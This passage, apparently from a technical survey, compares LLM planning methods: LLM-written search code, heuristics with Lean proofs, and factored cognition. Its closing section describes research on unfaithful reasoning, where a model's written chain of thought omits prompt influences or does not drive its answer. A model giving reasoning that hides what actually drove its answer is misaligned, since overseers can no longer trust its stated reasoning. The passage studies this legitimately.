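| 4 | Step 9, pick up yellow | Yellow is clear |
| 5 | Step 9, pick up yellow | Yellow is clear |
| 6 | Step 9, pick up yellow | Yellow is clear |
| 7 | After the last step | Red is on yellow, yellow is on blue |

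A reader can check each rejection by moving four real blocks. GPT-4 came close with its fourth plan, which contained exactly the ten actions needed but put red on yellow before moving yellow onto blue. VAL's message identified the blocked step but not the mistake in the order, and the sixth plan began with the same ten actions.

Over many runs, the rejections show where a model is weak. In the travel study, the budget and the choice of room were among the checks that failed most often. The rejections don't show how the model used the feedback. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't tell why the loop helped it as much as it did.

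A human reader has to catch any faults that the checkers don't cover, and may miss them. When 48 people worked on a block puzzle with suggestions from GPT-4, three accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of the three submitted it as their answer.

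## The language model writes the search program once

In LLM-Modulo, every new problem needs a new series of guesses from the language model. *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) proposed calling the model only before the search. The model writes two short Python functions for a whole class of problems: a *successor function*, which lists every state that one move can lead to, and a *goal test*, which checks whether a state is a solution. A person who understands the problem reads the code and tells the model about any mistakes. An ordinary search program then uses the functions to solve any number of problems of that class, with no further model calls.

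### Making 24 from four numbers

In the Game of 24, a player gets four numbers and has to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. A state is the list of numbers still available. A move takes two numbers off the list and puts back the result of one operation. The two functions could look like this:

```
def successors(state):
    new_states = []
    for i in range(len(state)):
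        for j in range(i):
            a, b = state[i], state[j]
            rest = [x for k, x in enumerate(state) if k not in (i, j)]
            results = [a + b, a * b, a - b, b - a]
            if b != 0: results.append(a / b)
            if a != 0: results.append(b / a)
            new_states += [rest + [r] for r in results]
    return new_states

def is_goal(state):
    return state == [24]
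```

Suppose the numbers are 1, 1, 4 and 6. Multiplying the two ones leaves 4, 6 and 1. Multiplying 6 by 1 leaves 4 and 6, and multiplying those leaves 24.

To find such a sequence, Katz and colleagues used breadth-first search, which examines all the states one move away, then all the states two moves away, and so on. Every move shortens the list by one number, so no game lasts longer than three moves, and we can work out how many states there are at most. Four numbers contain 6 pairs, and each pair has up to 6 results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. That gives 36 states after one move. Each of these has three numbers, which contain 3 pairs and so allow 18 moves, giving 36 × 18 = 648 states after two moves. The last pair has 6 possible results, giving 648 × 6 = 3,888 states after three. With the starting state, the total is

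```
1 + 36 + 648 + 3,888 = 4,573
```

A laptop can search that many states in a few milliseconds. Katz and colleagues had GPT-4 write the functions five times. The successor function took 1.2 model calls on average and the goal test took one, so a complete program took about 2.2. Each of the five programs found solutions to 1,361 of 1,362 puzzles and reported that the remaining one had none. Running through the whole set took between 1.9 and 6.8 seconds, about as long as GPT-4 needed for a single reply.

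Tree of Thoughts needs roughly 60 to 100 language model calls per puzzle. It solved 45% of 100 puzzles when it kept one partial solution at each level, and about 75% when it kept five. The difference in test sets hardly matters, because the 100 puzzles come from the same collection of 1,362.

Over the full collection, the programs needed one model call for every 619 puzzles. Even for a single puzzle, they would need fewer calls than a tree search, though asking the model for the answer directly would take only one. The count doesn't include the time a person spends checking the code.

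### Three more problems

Katz and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other problems. For each problem, all five programs solved every task. The last two columns show how many calls they project Tree of Thoughts and RAP would make on the same tasks.

| Problem | Tasks | Calls to write the code | Time for all tasks | Tree of Thoughts | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 1.9–6.8 s | 102,000 | 245,000 |
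| Small crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5.5–346 s | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| Block puzzles | 502 | 3.8 | 0.6–9.7 s | 201,000 | 482,000 |
| Logical deduction | 4,000 | 2.6 | 2.2–2.5 s | 600,000 | 1,440,000 |

The projections are rough, and most are probably too low, because Katz and colleagues assumed smaller searches than many of the original experiments used. Even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. They estimated that running RAP on all four sets would cost $14,000 at the prices of the time.

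The block puzzles had only four or five blocks, so none had more than 866 states. Breadth-first search examines short plans before long ones, so it guaranteed the shortest plan for each puzzle. The most efficient program generated 129,408 states in total. Katz and colleagues estimate that calling GPT-4 at each step instead would have taken about 14 days and cost over $1,000.

In the PrOntoQA logic problems, a state is the set of facts known so far, and each move applies a rule to add another fact. The program searches for a proof of the hypothesis and, if it finds none, for a proof of the opposite. All 4,000 answers and proofs were correct. RAP had got 94.2% of answers right but only 78.8% of proofs, so it sometimes reached the right answer through a faulty proof. The comparison is a little unfair to RAP, because the Python function takes the facts and rules as structured data rather than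 as English.

The crossword comparison is much less fair. Katz and colleagues gave their program ten possible answers to each clue, always including the right one, while Tree of Thoughts had to come up with the answers itself. Their program solved the part of a crossword that is easy to code, which is fitting words together so that the letters match.

### Checking the rules before the search

In RAP and Tree of Thoughts, the rules of the puzzle exist only in the model's replies. Someone can check each reply, but a model that gets the first hundred moves right may still get the next one wrong. A successor function is written before the first search begins, so a programmer can read it, run it on 1, 1, 4 and 6, and compare the result with a list made by hand. If the function and the goal test are correct, every search that uses them has the soundness and completeness of the search algorithm.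 The search can then also establish that a puzzle has no solution, which LLM-Modulo can't do.

The code also avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations. GPT-4's comments on its function might be wrong, but a reader can ignore them because the function determines the moves.

Katz and colleagues use a similar argument against calling the model at every step. To make such a search sound, a designer has to add a program that rejects invalid moves. That program has to contain the rules, so it may as well generate the moves too. The argument is convincing for puzzles but weaker for tasks like travel planning, where checking a plan is much easier than generating one.

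People reading the code can still miss errors. The goal test above checks whether the last number is exactly 24, as does the one GPT-4 wrote in an exchange printed in the paper. But Python rounds fractions, so it calculates 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), the solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8, as 23.99999999999999. The goal test rejects this result, and the search wrongly reports that the puzzle can't be solved. A plan validator wouldn't catch the error, because there is no plan to validate. A similar error could explain the one puzzle that all five programs reported as unsolvable, although Katz and colleagues say it has no solution.

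### Tests in place of the human corrector

In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues (2026) used automatic tests in place of the person who corrects the code. Their system, AutoToS, works in four steps.

1. The language model writes the successor function and the goal test.
2. The program runs the goal test on states with known answers. For the Game of 24, the list [24] is a goal, but [24, 1] isn't, because one number is left over.
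3. The program runs a search on a few example problems and watches for errors. Neither function may take longer than a second, and the successor function must not alter the state it receives. An optional *partial soundness test* looks for moves that are obviously wrong. In the Game of 24, it checks that each move shortens the list by exactly one number.
4. The program checks whether the successor function produces moves that are known to be possible. This step is optional too, since missing moves can hide solutions but can't produce false ones.

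When a test fails, the program sends the model the state that caused the failure, with instructions to work out what went wrong before rewriting the function. For example, some models wrote code that removed the two chosen numbers by value instead of by position. When this code adds 1 and 4 from the list 1, 1, 4, 6, it also deletes the second 1 and leaves only 6 and 5. The length check catches this error, but a test that looked only at first moves from four different numbers would miss it.

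Cao and colleagues tested five models on the four earlier problems and on 11 small levels of Sokoban. With the partial soundness test, GPT-4o's final programs solved every task from the four earlier problems and an average of 93% in Sokoban. GPT-4o needed 2.0 to 5.8 model calls per problem type, about as many as GPT-4 had needed with a human corrector. GPT-4o-mini needed up to 10 calls, but the tests greatly improved its programs. On the Game of 24, its first programs solved an average of 26% of the puzzles, and its final ones solved all of them.

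The tests can still miss serious errors. One Sokoban program written by Llama 3.1 70B checked whether a square was a wall but not whether it held a box, so the player could push boxes into each other. Without the partial soundness test, this program passed every other test and then solved no levels correctly. The partial soundness test would have caught the error by checking that no two objects share a square.

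In block puzzles, several models wrote code that didn't check whether the robot's hand was empty before taking a block off a tower. If the hand already held a block, that block vanished. The partial soundness test for this problem only checks that there are as many clear blocks as blocks on the table. It wouldn't reveal the missing block, because each remaining tower still has one top and one bottom.

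A test can also reject code that works. The function printed in *Thought of Search* always subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so 6 and 4 give 2 but never −2. AutoToS would count −2 as a missing move. But the shortcut loses no solutions, because any later step that uses −2 can use 2 instead and swap addition and subtraction.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing every test doesn't guarantee soundness or completeness, so they also validated each solution separately. People still have to choose the format of the states and provide the tests, which requires an understanding of the puzzle more than programming skill.

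### Heuristics written as code

Breadth-first search soon becomes too slow as problems grow. By the same calculation, four numbers give 4,573 states, five give 274,381, and six give over 24 million. Larger problems need a heuristic, which a language model can also write.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, started with planning domains that already had PDDL files. For each domain, they used the same prompt 25 times to have a language model write a heuristic as a program. The prompt contained the domain file, two sample tasks, and heuristics for two other domains as examples. They ran each of the 25 programs on a set of training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. No one corrected the code, and programs that crashed were not chosen.

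For block puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a heuristic that adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for every block on top of it. In the three-block puzzle, C sits on A and the goal is A on B on C. Under the two goal conditions, A and B are misplaced at the start, and A has one block on top, so the estimate is 4.

| First move | Estimate afterwards | Moves actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
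| C onto B | 4 | 3 |
| B onto C | 5 | 4 |

The search picks the move with the lowest estimate, correctly moving C to the table. The crude heuristic that counts unmet goal conditions led it to move B onto C, the worst of the three moves.

The main experiment used 720 test tasks from eight domains, most of them much larger than the training tasks. The planner solved 373 tasks with R1's heuristics and 243 with FF, a widely used general-purpose heuristic. Although this planner is a slow educational program written in Python, with R1's heuristics it also beat the fast C++ planner Fast Downward, which solved 324 with its best traditional heuristic. It about matched the strongest method that learns a heuristic for each domain, which solved 371.

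The advantage came largely from a few domains. R1's heuristics solved 66 block puzzles while FF solved 24, but they solved only 4 floor-painting tasks while FF solved 10. Heuristics from a smaller, 14-billion-parameter version of R1 solved only 214 tasks overall.

A bad heuristic can slow the search, but it can't make a plan invalid, because the planner still applies the rules itself. R1 wrote all 200 heuristics for about $6, and a user could solve thousands more tasks in the same domains without paying for another call.

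Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) left out the search altogether in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*. Their model writes a *policy*, a program that takes the current state and returns the next action. If that action is impossible, ordinary code replaces it with a random possible one, so every finished plan is valid. Policies were faster on simple problems, but heuristics combined with search solved more of the complex ones. The models sometimes wrote better programs when random symbols replaced the words in the PDDL file, whereas GPT-4 had performed much worse with disguised names when it planned directly.

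Heuristics for HTN planning are harder to write, because the program has to estimate the work in the pending tasks as well as the distance to a goal. Meneguzzi and colleagues asked nine models for such heuristics and tested them on 180 problems from seven domains. In a domain where trucks move stacked crates, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a heuristic that adds four actions (lift, load, unload and drop) for each crate in the way.

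A setup that Meneguzzi and colleagues chose in advance solved more problems than either of two general-purpose heuristics in the same planner. They matched PANDA, the leading HTN planner, only by taking the best result from all nine models for each problem. Those choices require seeing the results first, so the combined score shows what the heuristics could achieve together rather than what a user would get from one of them. The test problems also included the one used to choose each heuristic.

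### Proving that a heuristic never overestimates

In the three-block puzzle, R1's heuristic estimates 4 moves from the start, although three are enough. Overestimates are harmless if any valid plan is acceptable, but they can prevent a search from finding the shortest one.

A* is the standard search algorithm for finding the lowest-cost plan. It continues from the state with the lowest total of the cost so far plus a heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. Suppose the best plan costs 10 and A* is about to return a plan that costs 12. Some state on the best plan must still be waiting to be explored. If the heuristic is *admissible*, meaning it never overestimates, that state's total is at most 10, so A* would already have continued from there. But if the heuristic overestimates the state's remaining cost by 5, the total could be 15, and A* would return the worse plan.

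Tests can't establish this property, because it has to hold in every state of every task, however large. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model write each heuristic together with a formal proof, which the proof checker Lean verified. The proof only has to show that the estimate is zero at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action costs. If every action costs 1 and the estimate starts at 5, reaching zero takes at least five actions, so no plan can be shorter.

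One of the domains has a lift that takes passengers to their floors. The heuristic for it is

```
2 × passengers waiting + passengers aboard + floors still to visit
```

The estimate adds two actions for each waiting passenger, who has to get in and out, one for each passenger already aboard, who only has to get out, and one for each floor still to visit. Those are the floors, other than the current one, where someone is waiting or wants to go. Suppose the lift is on floor 1 with one passenger going to floor 5, and another passenger is waiting on floor 3 to go to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5, and the best plan also has five actions: go to 3, let the passenger in, go to 5, and let each passenger out.

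The estimate is sometimes too low, but this doesn't affect the guarantee. If the lift is empty on floor 1 and two passengers on floors 2 and 3 want to swap floors, the estimate is 4 + 0 + 2 = 6. The lift has to visit one of the floors twice, so the shortest plan takes seven actions.

A heuristic that always returns zero is admissible but doesn't help the search. LeanPlan therefore also requires that a search using the heuristic solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading planner for finding optimal plans, and examine fewer states on the tasks that both solve. An automatic check also rejects proofs that use Lean's commands for skipping a step.

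GPT-5.6 Sol produced an accepted heuristic and proof for each of the thirteen domains in the experiment. LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition tasks, and Scorpion solved 221. Much of that lead came from one domain in which workers collect spanners, and without it LeanPlan led by 209 to 191. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains. Pereira and colleagues also created three new domains that the model couldn't have seen in public training data. LeanPlan solved 67 of the 270 tasks in these domains, and Scorpion solved 51.

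The model took an average of 70 minutes per domain, at an average cost of $17.30. Across all domains, the cost was about 65 cents for each of the 348 tasks that LeanPlan solved, and new tasks in the same domains need no further model calls. However, $17.30 would be a lot to pay for a single task. The model also processed about 34 million input tokens per domain, most of them repeated text that the provider had cached. PDDLCoder would process about as many on 195 problems.

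The proofs can depend on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no block has two blocks directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before each search and rejects tasks that break them, as 3 of the 1,170 test tasks did. The checks also exposed a mistake in the competition's training tasks, where the file listed a tile as free although a robot was standing on it. The guarantee covers only domains in which every action has the same cost, and it doesn't certify that a task is unsolvable.

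### Problems that are hard to code

Each of these methods works only if someone can write down the states and the rules in full. Code is more flexible than PDDL for this. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes problems as Rust programs and includes several that are hard to express in PDDL. But AutoToS works only on problems in which the program has access to the whole state and every action has one definite result. A robot in a kitchen meets neither condition, because it can't see inside closed cupboards and may drop what it picks up.

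Code also can't tell whether a word answers a crossword clue, though it can check that two words cross at the same letter. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the possible answers. A user could instead ask a language model for them before the search, which would take ten calls for ten clues. The search would then fail whenever the right word was missing from the model's list.

King's agent would be even harder to convert. Nobody can write a function that lists what a user might say next, or one that tests whether the user will be satisfied, so the search would still need a model call at every step.

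## Factored cognition in place of tree search

People usually judge whether a clinical trial was well run by splitting the question into smaller ones. A search program with coded rules can't help with that question, because nobody can write a goal test for it in Python. The 2023 commenter wanted a planner similar to factored cognition, which makes the splitting explicit. Ought, a non-profit research group, studied factored cognition in experiments with people in 2018 and built language-model programs around it in 2022 and 2023.

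### How the recursion works

Ought explains factored cognition with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You could look up some facts and do some calculations, but you couldn't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Then suppose you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you see their answers immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants too, more than 10,000 workers can put in over 2,500 hours in total, with none spending more than 15 minutes.

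In a talk from May 2018, Ought described how people could do factored cognition. Each question gets its own workspace, where one person can write notes, ask sub-questions or reply. A different person answers each sub-question in a new workspace and can split it again. Every workspace has a budget, which the person using it divides among the sub-questions, so the tree of questions can't grow forever. Each person sees only their own question and the answers to their own sub-questions.

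For example, workers could split a question about the trip to Myrtle Beach like this (the prices are invented):

```
Can we do the three-day trip for $1,400?        Yes, for about $1,270
  What does the cheapest return flight cost?    $620
  What does the cheapest room cost?             $410
    Which rooms accept a stay this short?       B, D and F
    Which of B, D and F costs least?            D, at $410
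  What will meals cost?                         $240
```

The person who compares rooms B, D and F knows nothing about the flight or the budget, which also makes this split risky. The cheapest flight might leave on a Friday while the cheapest room is available only from Sunday, and neither worker would notice. As in the three-block puzzle, someone higher up has to foresee the conflict and prevent it, here by choosing the dates first and including them in both questions.

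Some questions involve more text than anyone can read in 15 minutes, so Ought lets workers pass along pointers, which are references to larger objects such as books, without opening them. With pointers, the method can in principle run any algorithm, because workers can carry out the steps of a programming language by hand. It therefore fails on a problem only when nobody can find a way to build the solution out of short tasks.

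A program can also store what workers do and reuse it when the same situation comes up again. Ought (2018) reported in its end-of-year update that Derek Elkins, one of its engineers, used question-answering to evaluate two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. The stored actions were then enough to evaluate every later expression without a person's help.

In the talk, Ought acknowledged that its approach resembled good old-fashioned AI (GOFAI). It hoped to succeed where GOFAI had failed because it was "okay with exponentially expensive computations", which it never planned to run in full. Instead, it would train a model to imitate their results. This complicates the commenter's claim that a planner similar to factored cognition would be more efficient than MCTS, because splitting up tasks in Ought's plan required an extremely large amount of computation,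 and training had to provide the efficiency.

### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on Ought's board, explained the training by comparing it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In his account, the program learns to predict which move it will eventually choose and who will win. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of MCTS guided by both predictions. The search finds better moves than the move prediction alone, and the network is then trained to predict the search's result directly. DeepSeek later tried to copy the same cycle from AlphaZero.

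Christiano calls the step that improves on the model's first guess *amplification* and the training step that follows *distillation*. MCTS is one way to amplify a model, and splitting a question into smaller ones could be another.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Amplification by splitting questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | The chosen move and the winner | The answer to a question |
| Many calls improve it by | Searching possible moves | Answering the parts and combining them |
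| Training teaches it to | Pick the search's move directly | Give the combined answer directly |
| An outside result comes from | The end of the game | Nowhere, in general |

The last row contains the main argument for replacing MCTS. A search needs a score to maximise, and most questions don't come with one, so King's agent has to predict its score. Christiano points out that it is unclear where to get a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about. He therefore doubted that a system using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would stay aligned. Letting a model think longer might keep it aligned, provided it was close enough to aligned at the start. Ought argues similarly in its talk that a bad outcome would have to come from a sequence of reasoning steps that people endorsed, but concedes that this is far from a guarantee.

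But training on a score also corrects mistakes. In the comments, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. A tree of questions has no such outside result. If the model wrongly labels every cheap hotel unsafe, its assistants probably make the same error, and training on their combined answers would reinforce it. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense.

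The comparison also can't show that amplification is safe. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, notes that people often measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating its abilities from its alignment. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore evidence that the cycle can make a model more capable, but it gives little evidence about whether the cycle would preserve the model's goals.

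Distillation is essential to limit the number of workers. If every worker has two assistants, ten levels of assistants make a tree of 2,047 workers for a single question. If a trained model can stand in for the whole previous tree, each new round needs only three workers, one at the top and two assistants. Ought said in 2018 that doing this in rich domains would take much better machine learning than existed at the time. A commenter on Christiano's post thought making distillation safe was harder than amplification, while Christiano's *Capability amplification* (2019) described amplification as less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined.

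The 2023 commenter did not mention training. A planner that splits each question as it arrives must make every call in the tree, so the compute it uses depends on the tree's size and how often a part goes wrong.

### When splitting is cheaper than searching

A search tree and a decomposition can have the same shape. With three branches per node and two levels below the root, both have 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes. A search needs only one good path because its branches are alternatives, whereas a decomposition combines its branches into one answer, so a single mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

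Suppose a worker answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent. The chance that all 13 answers are right is

```
0.95 ^ 13 = 0.51
```

This assumes one model call per question. If the model splits a question in one call and combines the answers in another, the four questions with parts take two calls each. That raises the total to 17 calls and lowers the chance that all are right to 42%. Some mistakes are harmless. If the worker in the travel example underestimates the cost of meals by $50, the trip is still affordable.

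The search has a different weakness, which is that it depends on recognising the good path. Suppose each of its nine endings has an independent 20% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 87%, and a perfect checker would find it. If the model does the checking instead, accepting 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the program returns the first answer the model accepts, the success rate falls to 44%.

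A checker also helps a decomposition, but how much depends on where it is applied. The table assumes three parts per question, 95% reliability, and a checker that uses no compute and is never wrong. If the checker finds an error, the program repeats either the whole tree or just the faulty part, independently of the previous attempt.

| Levels below the question | Calls in the tree | Chance that all are right | Calls per success, checking only the final answer | Calls per success, checking every part |
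|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 81% | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 13 | 51% | 25 | 14 |
| 3 | 40 | 13% | 311 | 42 |
| 4 | 121 | 0.2% | 60,000 | 127 |

Checking every part of a decomposition keeps the computation roughly proportional to the size of the tree. A large decomposition without these checks will almost certainly fail unless each model call is extremely reliable. Where no program can check the parts, taking a vote among several answers to the same question can remove some of the errors.

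The two-level tree has nine questions at the bottom, so a tree search on a task of the same size has to go nine steps deep if it handles one piece of work per step. Ten rollouts with three successors per state could then generate 270 successors. The decomposition needs about 25 calls per success, even if the program checks only the final answer. That rises to 236 calls at 80% reliability, nearly as many as the search, and to over 500 at 75%. The comparison is only approximate because the search might not succeed in those ten rollouts.

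Factoring a problem can save the most work when it involves many choices that don't affect each other. As *My decomposition of the alignment problem* puts it, factoring allows degrees of freedom to "add up instead of multiply". For example, a lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. A thief needs at most 30 tries if each dial clicks at the right digit, but up to 1,000 without the clicks, even though the dials are still separate.

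Splitting a task into parts takes less computation than searching when the task is long, its parts hardly affect each other, and either the model is reliable on each part or a program can check its answers. Search works better when the model often fails on single steps but a program can recognise a finished solution, as in the Game of 24. If the model can answer the whole question correctly in one call, both methods waste computation.

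### GPT-3 on arithmetic

EleutherAI measured how errors build up when GPT-3 solves arithmetic problems in steps. The group chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was bad at it and a program could easily generate and grade the problems.

In the first experiment, GPT-3 worked from the innermost brackets outwards. Given (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1, it would write (18 + 7) × 1 − 1, then 25 × 1 − 1, then 25 − 1, then 24. In a second, branched experiment, it evaluated functions that each used the previous function twice. The program used separate requests to find out which values GPT-3 needed and to combine them, which is much closer to Ought's recursion.

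| Depth | Brackets, in steps | Brackets, directly | Functions, in parts | Functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting the problems helped at every depth, but accuracy fell quickly as they grew, and faster when they branched. Extra computation alone didn't explain the gain, since GPT-3 did slightly worse when the direct prompt was padded with spaces to match the length of the step-by-step version.

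EleutherAI points out that the final answer is valid only if every step is correct. In the bracket problems, the share of wrong steps also rose with depth, from 34% at the first depth to 80% at the third, where nearly half the replies were malformed, mostly because of unbalanced brackets. The calculation with 95% reliability is too optimistic here because it assumes that a step is equally hard in small and large problems. GPT-3 had to copy out the rest of the expression at each step, whereas an isolated worker would have seen only 9 × 2.

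GPT-3 may also have scored low on the functions because it learned bad arithmetic from its prompts. The example prompt that EleutherAI prints for combining values contains mistakes, such as replacing 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 with 35 + 38 before giving the correct total of 76.

On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 got between 20.8% and 22.5% right, hardly better than guessing. These problems often require a relation such as distance = speed × time, which the worked examples used without stating. Being able to follow given steps helps little if the hard part is working out how to break the problem into steps. Where the steps are obvious, as in arithmetic with brackets, ordinary code can do the whole calculation without GPT-3.

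### Finding the step that fails

By 2022, Ought was using language models in Elicit, a research assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe in *Iterated Decomposition* how they improved Elicit's programs. A developer starts with a simple split of the task into steps, runs it on papers with known answers, looks for the step that caused each failure, changes that step and tries again.

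To find the faulty step, the developers used the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool that Ought released in 2022. ICE records the function calls in a Python program, including the prompts and replies, and displays them as a tree. Clicking on a call shows its inputs, output and the code that produced it. Developers can also list all calls to one function, which helps when a run contains hundreds or thousands of model calls. Within a prompt, ICE colours the text that the program inserted, so a wrong excerpt is easy to spot.

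Elicit's original program had two steps. A small ranking model selected the most relevant paragraph of a paper, and GPT-3's successor text-davinci-002 answered the question from that paragraph alone. Reppert and colleagues improved its accuracy on three tasks:

| Task | Answers tested | Original program | Final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a medical trial | 20 | 25% | 65% |
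| Report how well participants kept to their treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The placebo task began with a simpler question, whether the trial used a placebo. The original program got 14 of 48 trials wrong, and in each case its first step had missed the clearest passage. The developers added two ways to find the answer. One identified the groups in the trial and checked whether any of them received a placebo. The other checked every paragraph for information about the placebo and combined the results. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%.

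ICE's record showed that almost all of this gain came from reading every paragraph, and very little from the more elaborate reasoning about the groups. The final score alone wouldn't have shown this. Reppert and colleagues also wrote a simple keyword search for words like "placebo" and "open-label", which got 94% right without a language model, but only 10% when describing the placebo.

The errors on the second task were similar. Most were false claims that a paper didn't mention how well participants had kept to their treatment. All 51 of these came from selecting the wrong paragraph. Reppert and colleagues used text-davinci-002 to score each paragraph by how likely the model was to reply that the answer wasn't there, and kept the paragraphs with low scores. This raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding examples of good answers to the prompt raised it to 70%. The same two changes produced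 the gain on language-processing papers.

These gains are weaker evidence for splitting than they look. The original program already split the work, and on two of the three tasks the improvement came from better selection and better examples, with the same two steps. On the second task, accuracy fell from 61% to 54% when the developers added a step in which the model looked at the selected paragraphs together and discarded unnecessary ones. The test sets were also small, and the gain on the first task amounts to eight more placebo descriptions.

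Reppert and colleagues don't compare the number of model calls. The original program needed one call to text-davinci-002 per question. Scoring every paragraph of a 60-paragraph paper takes 60 more. They list reducing the compute needed for complex decompositions, for example through distillation, as future work. They expected that without better tools, training on final results would eventually "crush" this approach in performance.

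In these programs, the developer chose the order of the steps, and the model made only occasional choices. The developer could also decide what information each call received. If one call writes down some reasoning and a second call has only that reasoning to work from, the second call's answer must depend on it. When a model writes its chain of thought and answer in a single reply, readers can't verify this from the text, and ICE can't show what happens inside a call. Other researchers have tested how much splitting a task into separate calls makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful.

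### People who saw only part of the problem

In Ought's 2018 experiments, participants had to work out for themselves how to split up a task, whereas in all of its later case studies, developers who understood the whole task designed the split. Ought ran seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations, using a web app called Mosaic. In most sessions, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

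A question that took one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one or two hours this way. The groups solved only a few of the problems they tried. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and cautiously concluded that factored cognition seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. It also found that the 90-second limit rushed workers, which might have made the problems harder than necessary, and came to prefer limiting how much text a worker could read and write.

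Another experiment, Relay, dropped the recursion. Each participant worked on a maths or programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next participant. Ninety-eight people signed up, made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, and solved four of them.

One player later recalled ten-page documents that took the whole ten minutes to read. The player made the most progress when the notes set out a clear next step that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This supports the idea behind factored cognition, but it also shows how much progress depends on an earlier participant finding such a step.

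Relay is weak evidence about the recursive method. Participants could see everything that earlier participants had written, and the average puzzle received only about 70 minutes of work in total. The organiser later said it was unclear whether the puzzles, the teams or the software were to blame. Before the first game, another alignment researcher had predicted that a very hard puzzle would take a team more than 50 times as long as one person. He was more optimistic about puzzles that one person could solve in 45 minutes, and would have been more optimistic still if each player had had half an hour.

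John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, drew a much harsher conclusion in a LessWrong post he called a rant. A participant had told him that progress in Relay mostly didn't accumulate, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would have expected this. He argued by analogy that a business owner who also knows the law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together.

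An engineer gave a similar example in the comments. A problem with a laser is sometimes easiest to solve by changing an algorithm, or by realising that the customer needs something else. A team of ten can find such solutions if its members constantly explain things to each other and understand much of each other's work. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time on it.

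Wentworth also worried about which answers would reach the top of a very large tree. A worker far down might ignore the question and reply with an urgent, alarming but mistaken message for the person at the top. If the message is persuasive, each worker above may pass it on. A large enough tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would spread furthest, even if every worker meant well.

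Several replies argued that a tree of AI models would differ from a company. Copies of one model could share a goal, which would remove much of the office politics. Developers could also work out a detailed way of cooperating once and use it for every copy, whereas a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted the second point but thought it needed to be more central to the proposals and to be tested on people. He answered the suggestion that vastly larger organisations might work differently by saying that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

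Wentworth's objection is strongest against factored cognition as a general way to align AI. That plan requires splitting nearly every problem that comes up, including the sub-problems, and one that doesn't split could be enough to make the plan fail. The objection is weaker against the 2023 commenter's planner, which could use splitting only where it works. Wentworth grants that some problems can be split, and gives production lines as an example.

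Tree search doesn't require splitting a problem into parts that are solved separately. When RAP answers the next sub-question of a maths problem, its prompt includes the earlier sub-questions and their answers, so no one has to decide in advance which facts that step will need.

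## Whether decomposed answers show the reasoning behind them

RAP's prompts give the model context for each new sub-question, but anything else in a prompt, such as a user's opinion, can also influence every step without appearing in the reasoning. Factored cognition withholds most of that context. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether this makes a model's written reasoning more faithful.

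They looked for two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In *biased reasoning*, something in the prompt changes the answer but the model never mentions it. In *ignored reasoning*, the model writes out its steps but would have given the same answer without them.

### Three ways to answer one question

One of the questions was whether Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The researchers had the model answer in three ways.

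With *chain of thought*, the model wrote in a single reply that Scooby is about the size of a Great Dane and weighs perhaps 150 pounds, that a pouch is about as big as a small pillowcase, and that he therefore wouldn't fit. The model then received a second prompt for its final choice.

With *chain-of-thought decomposition*, the model also writes a single reply, but as a series of subquestions and answers. In one example, the subquestions were what kind of animal Scooby-Doo is, how big an average Great Dane is, and how big an average pouch is.

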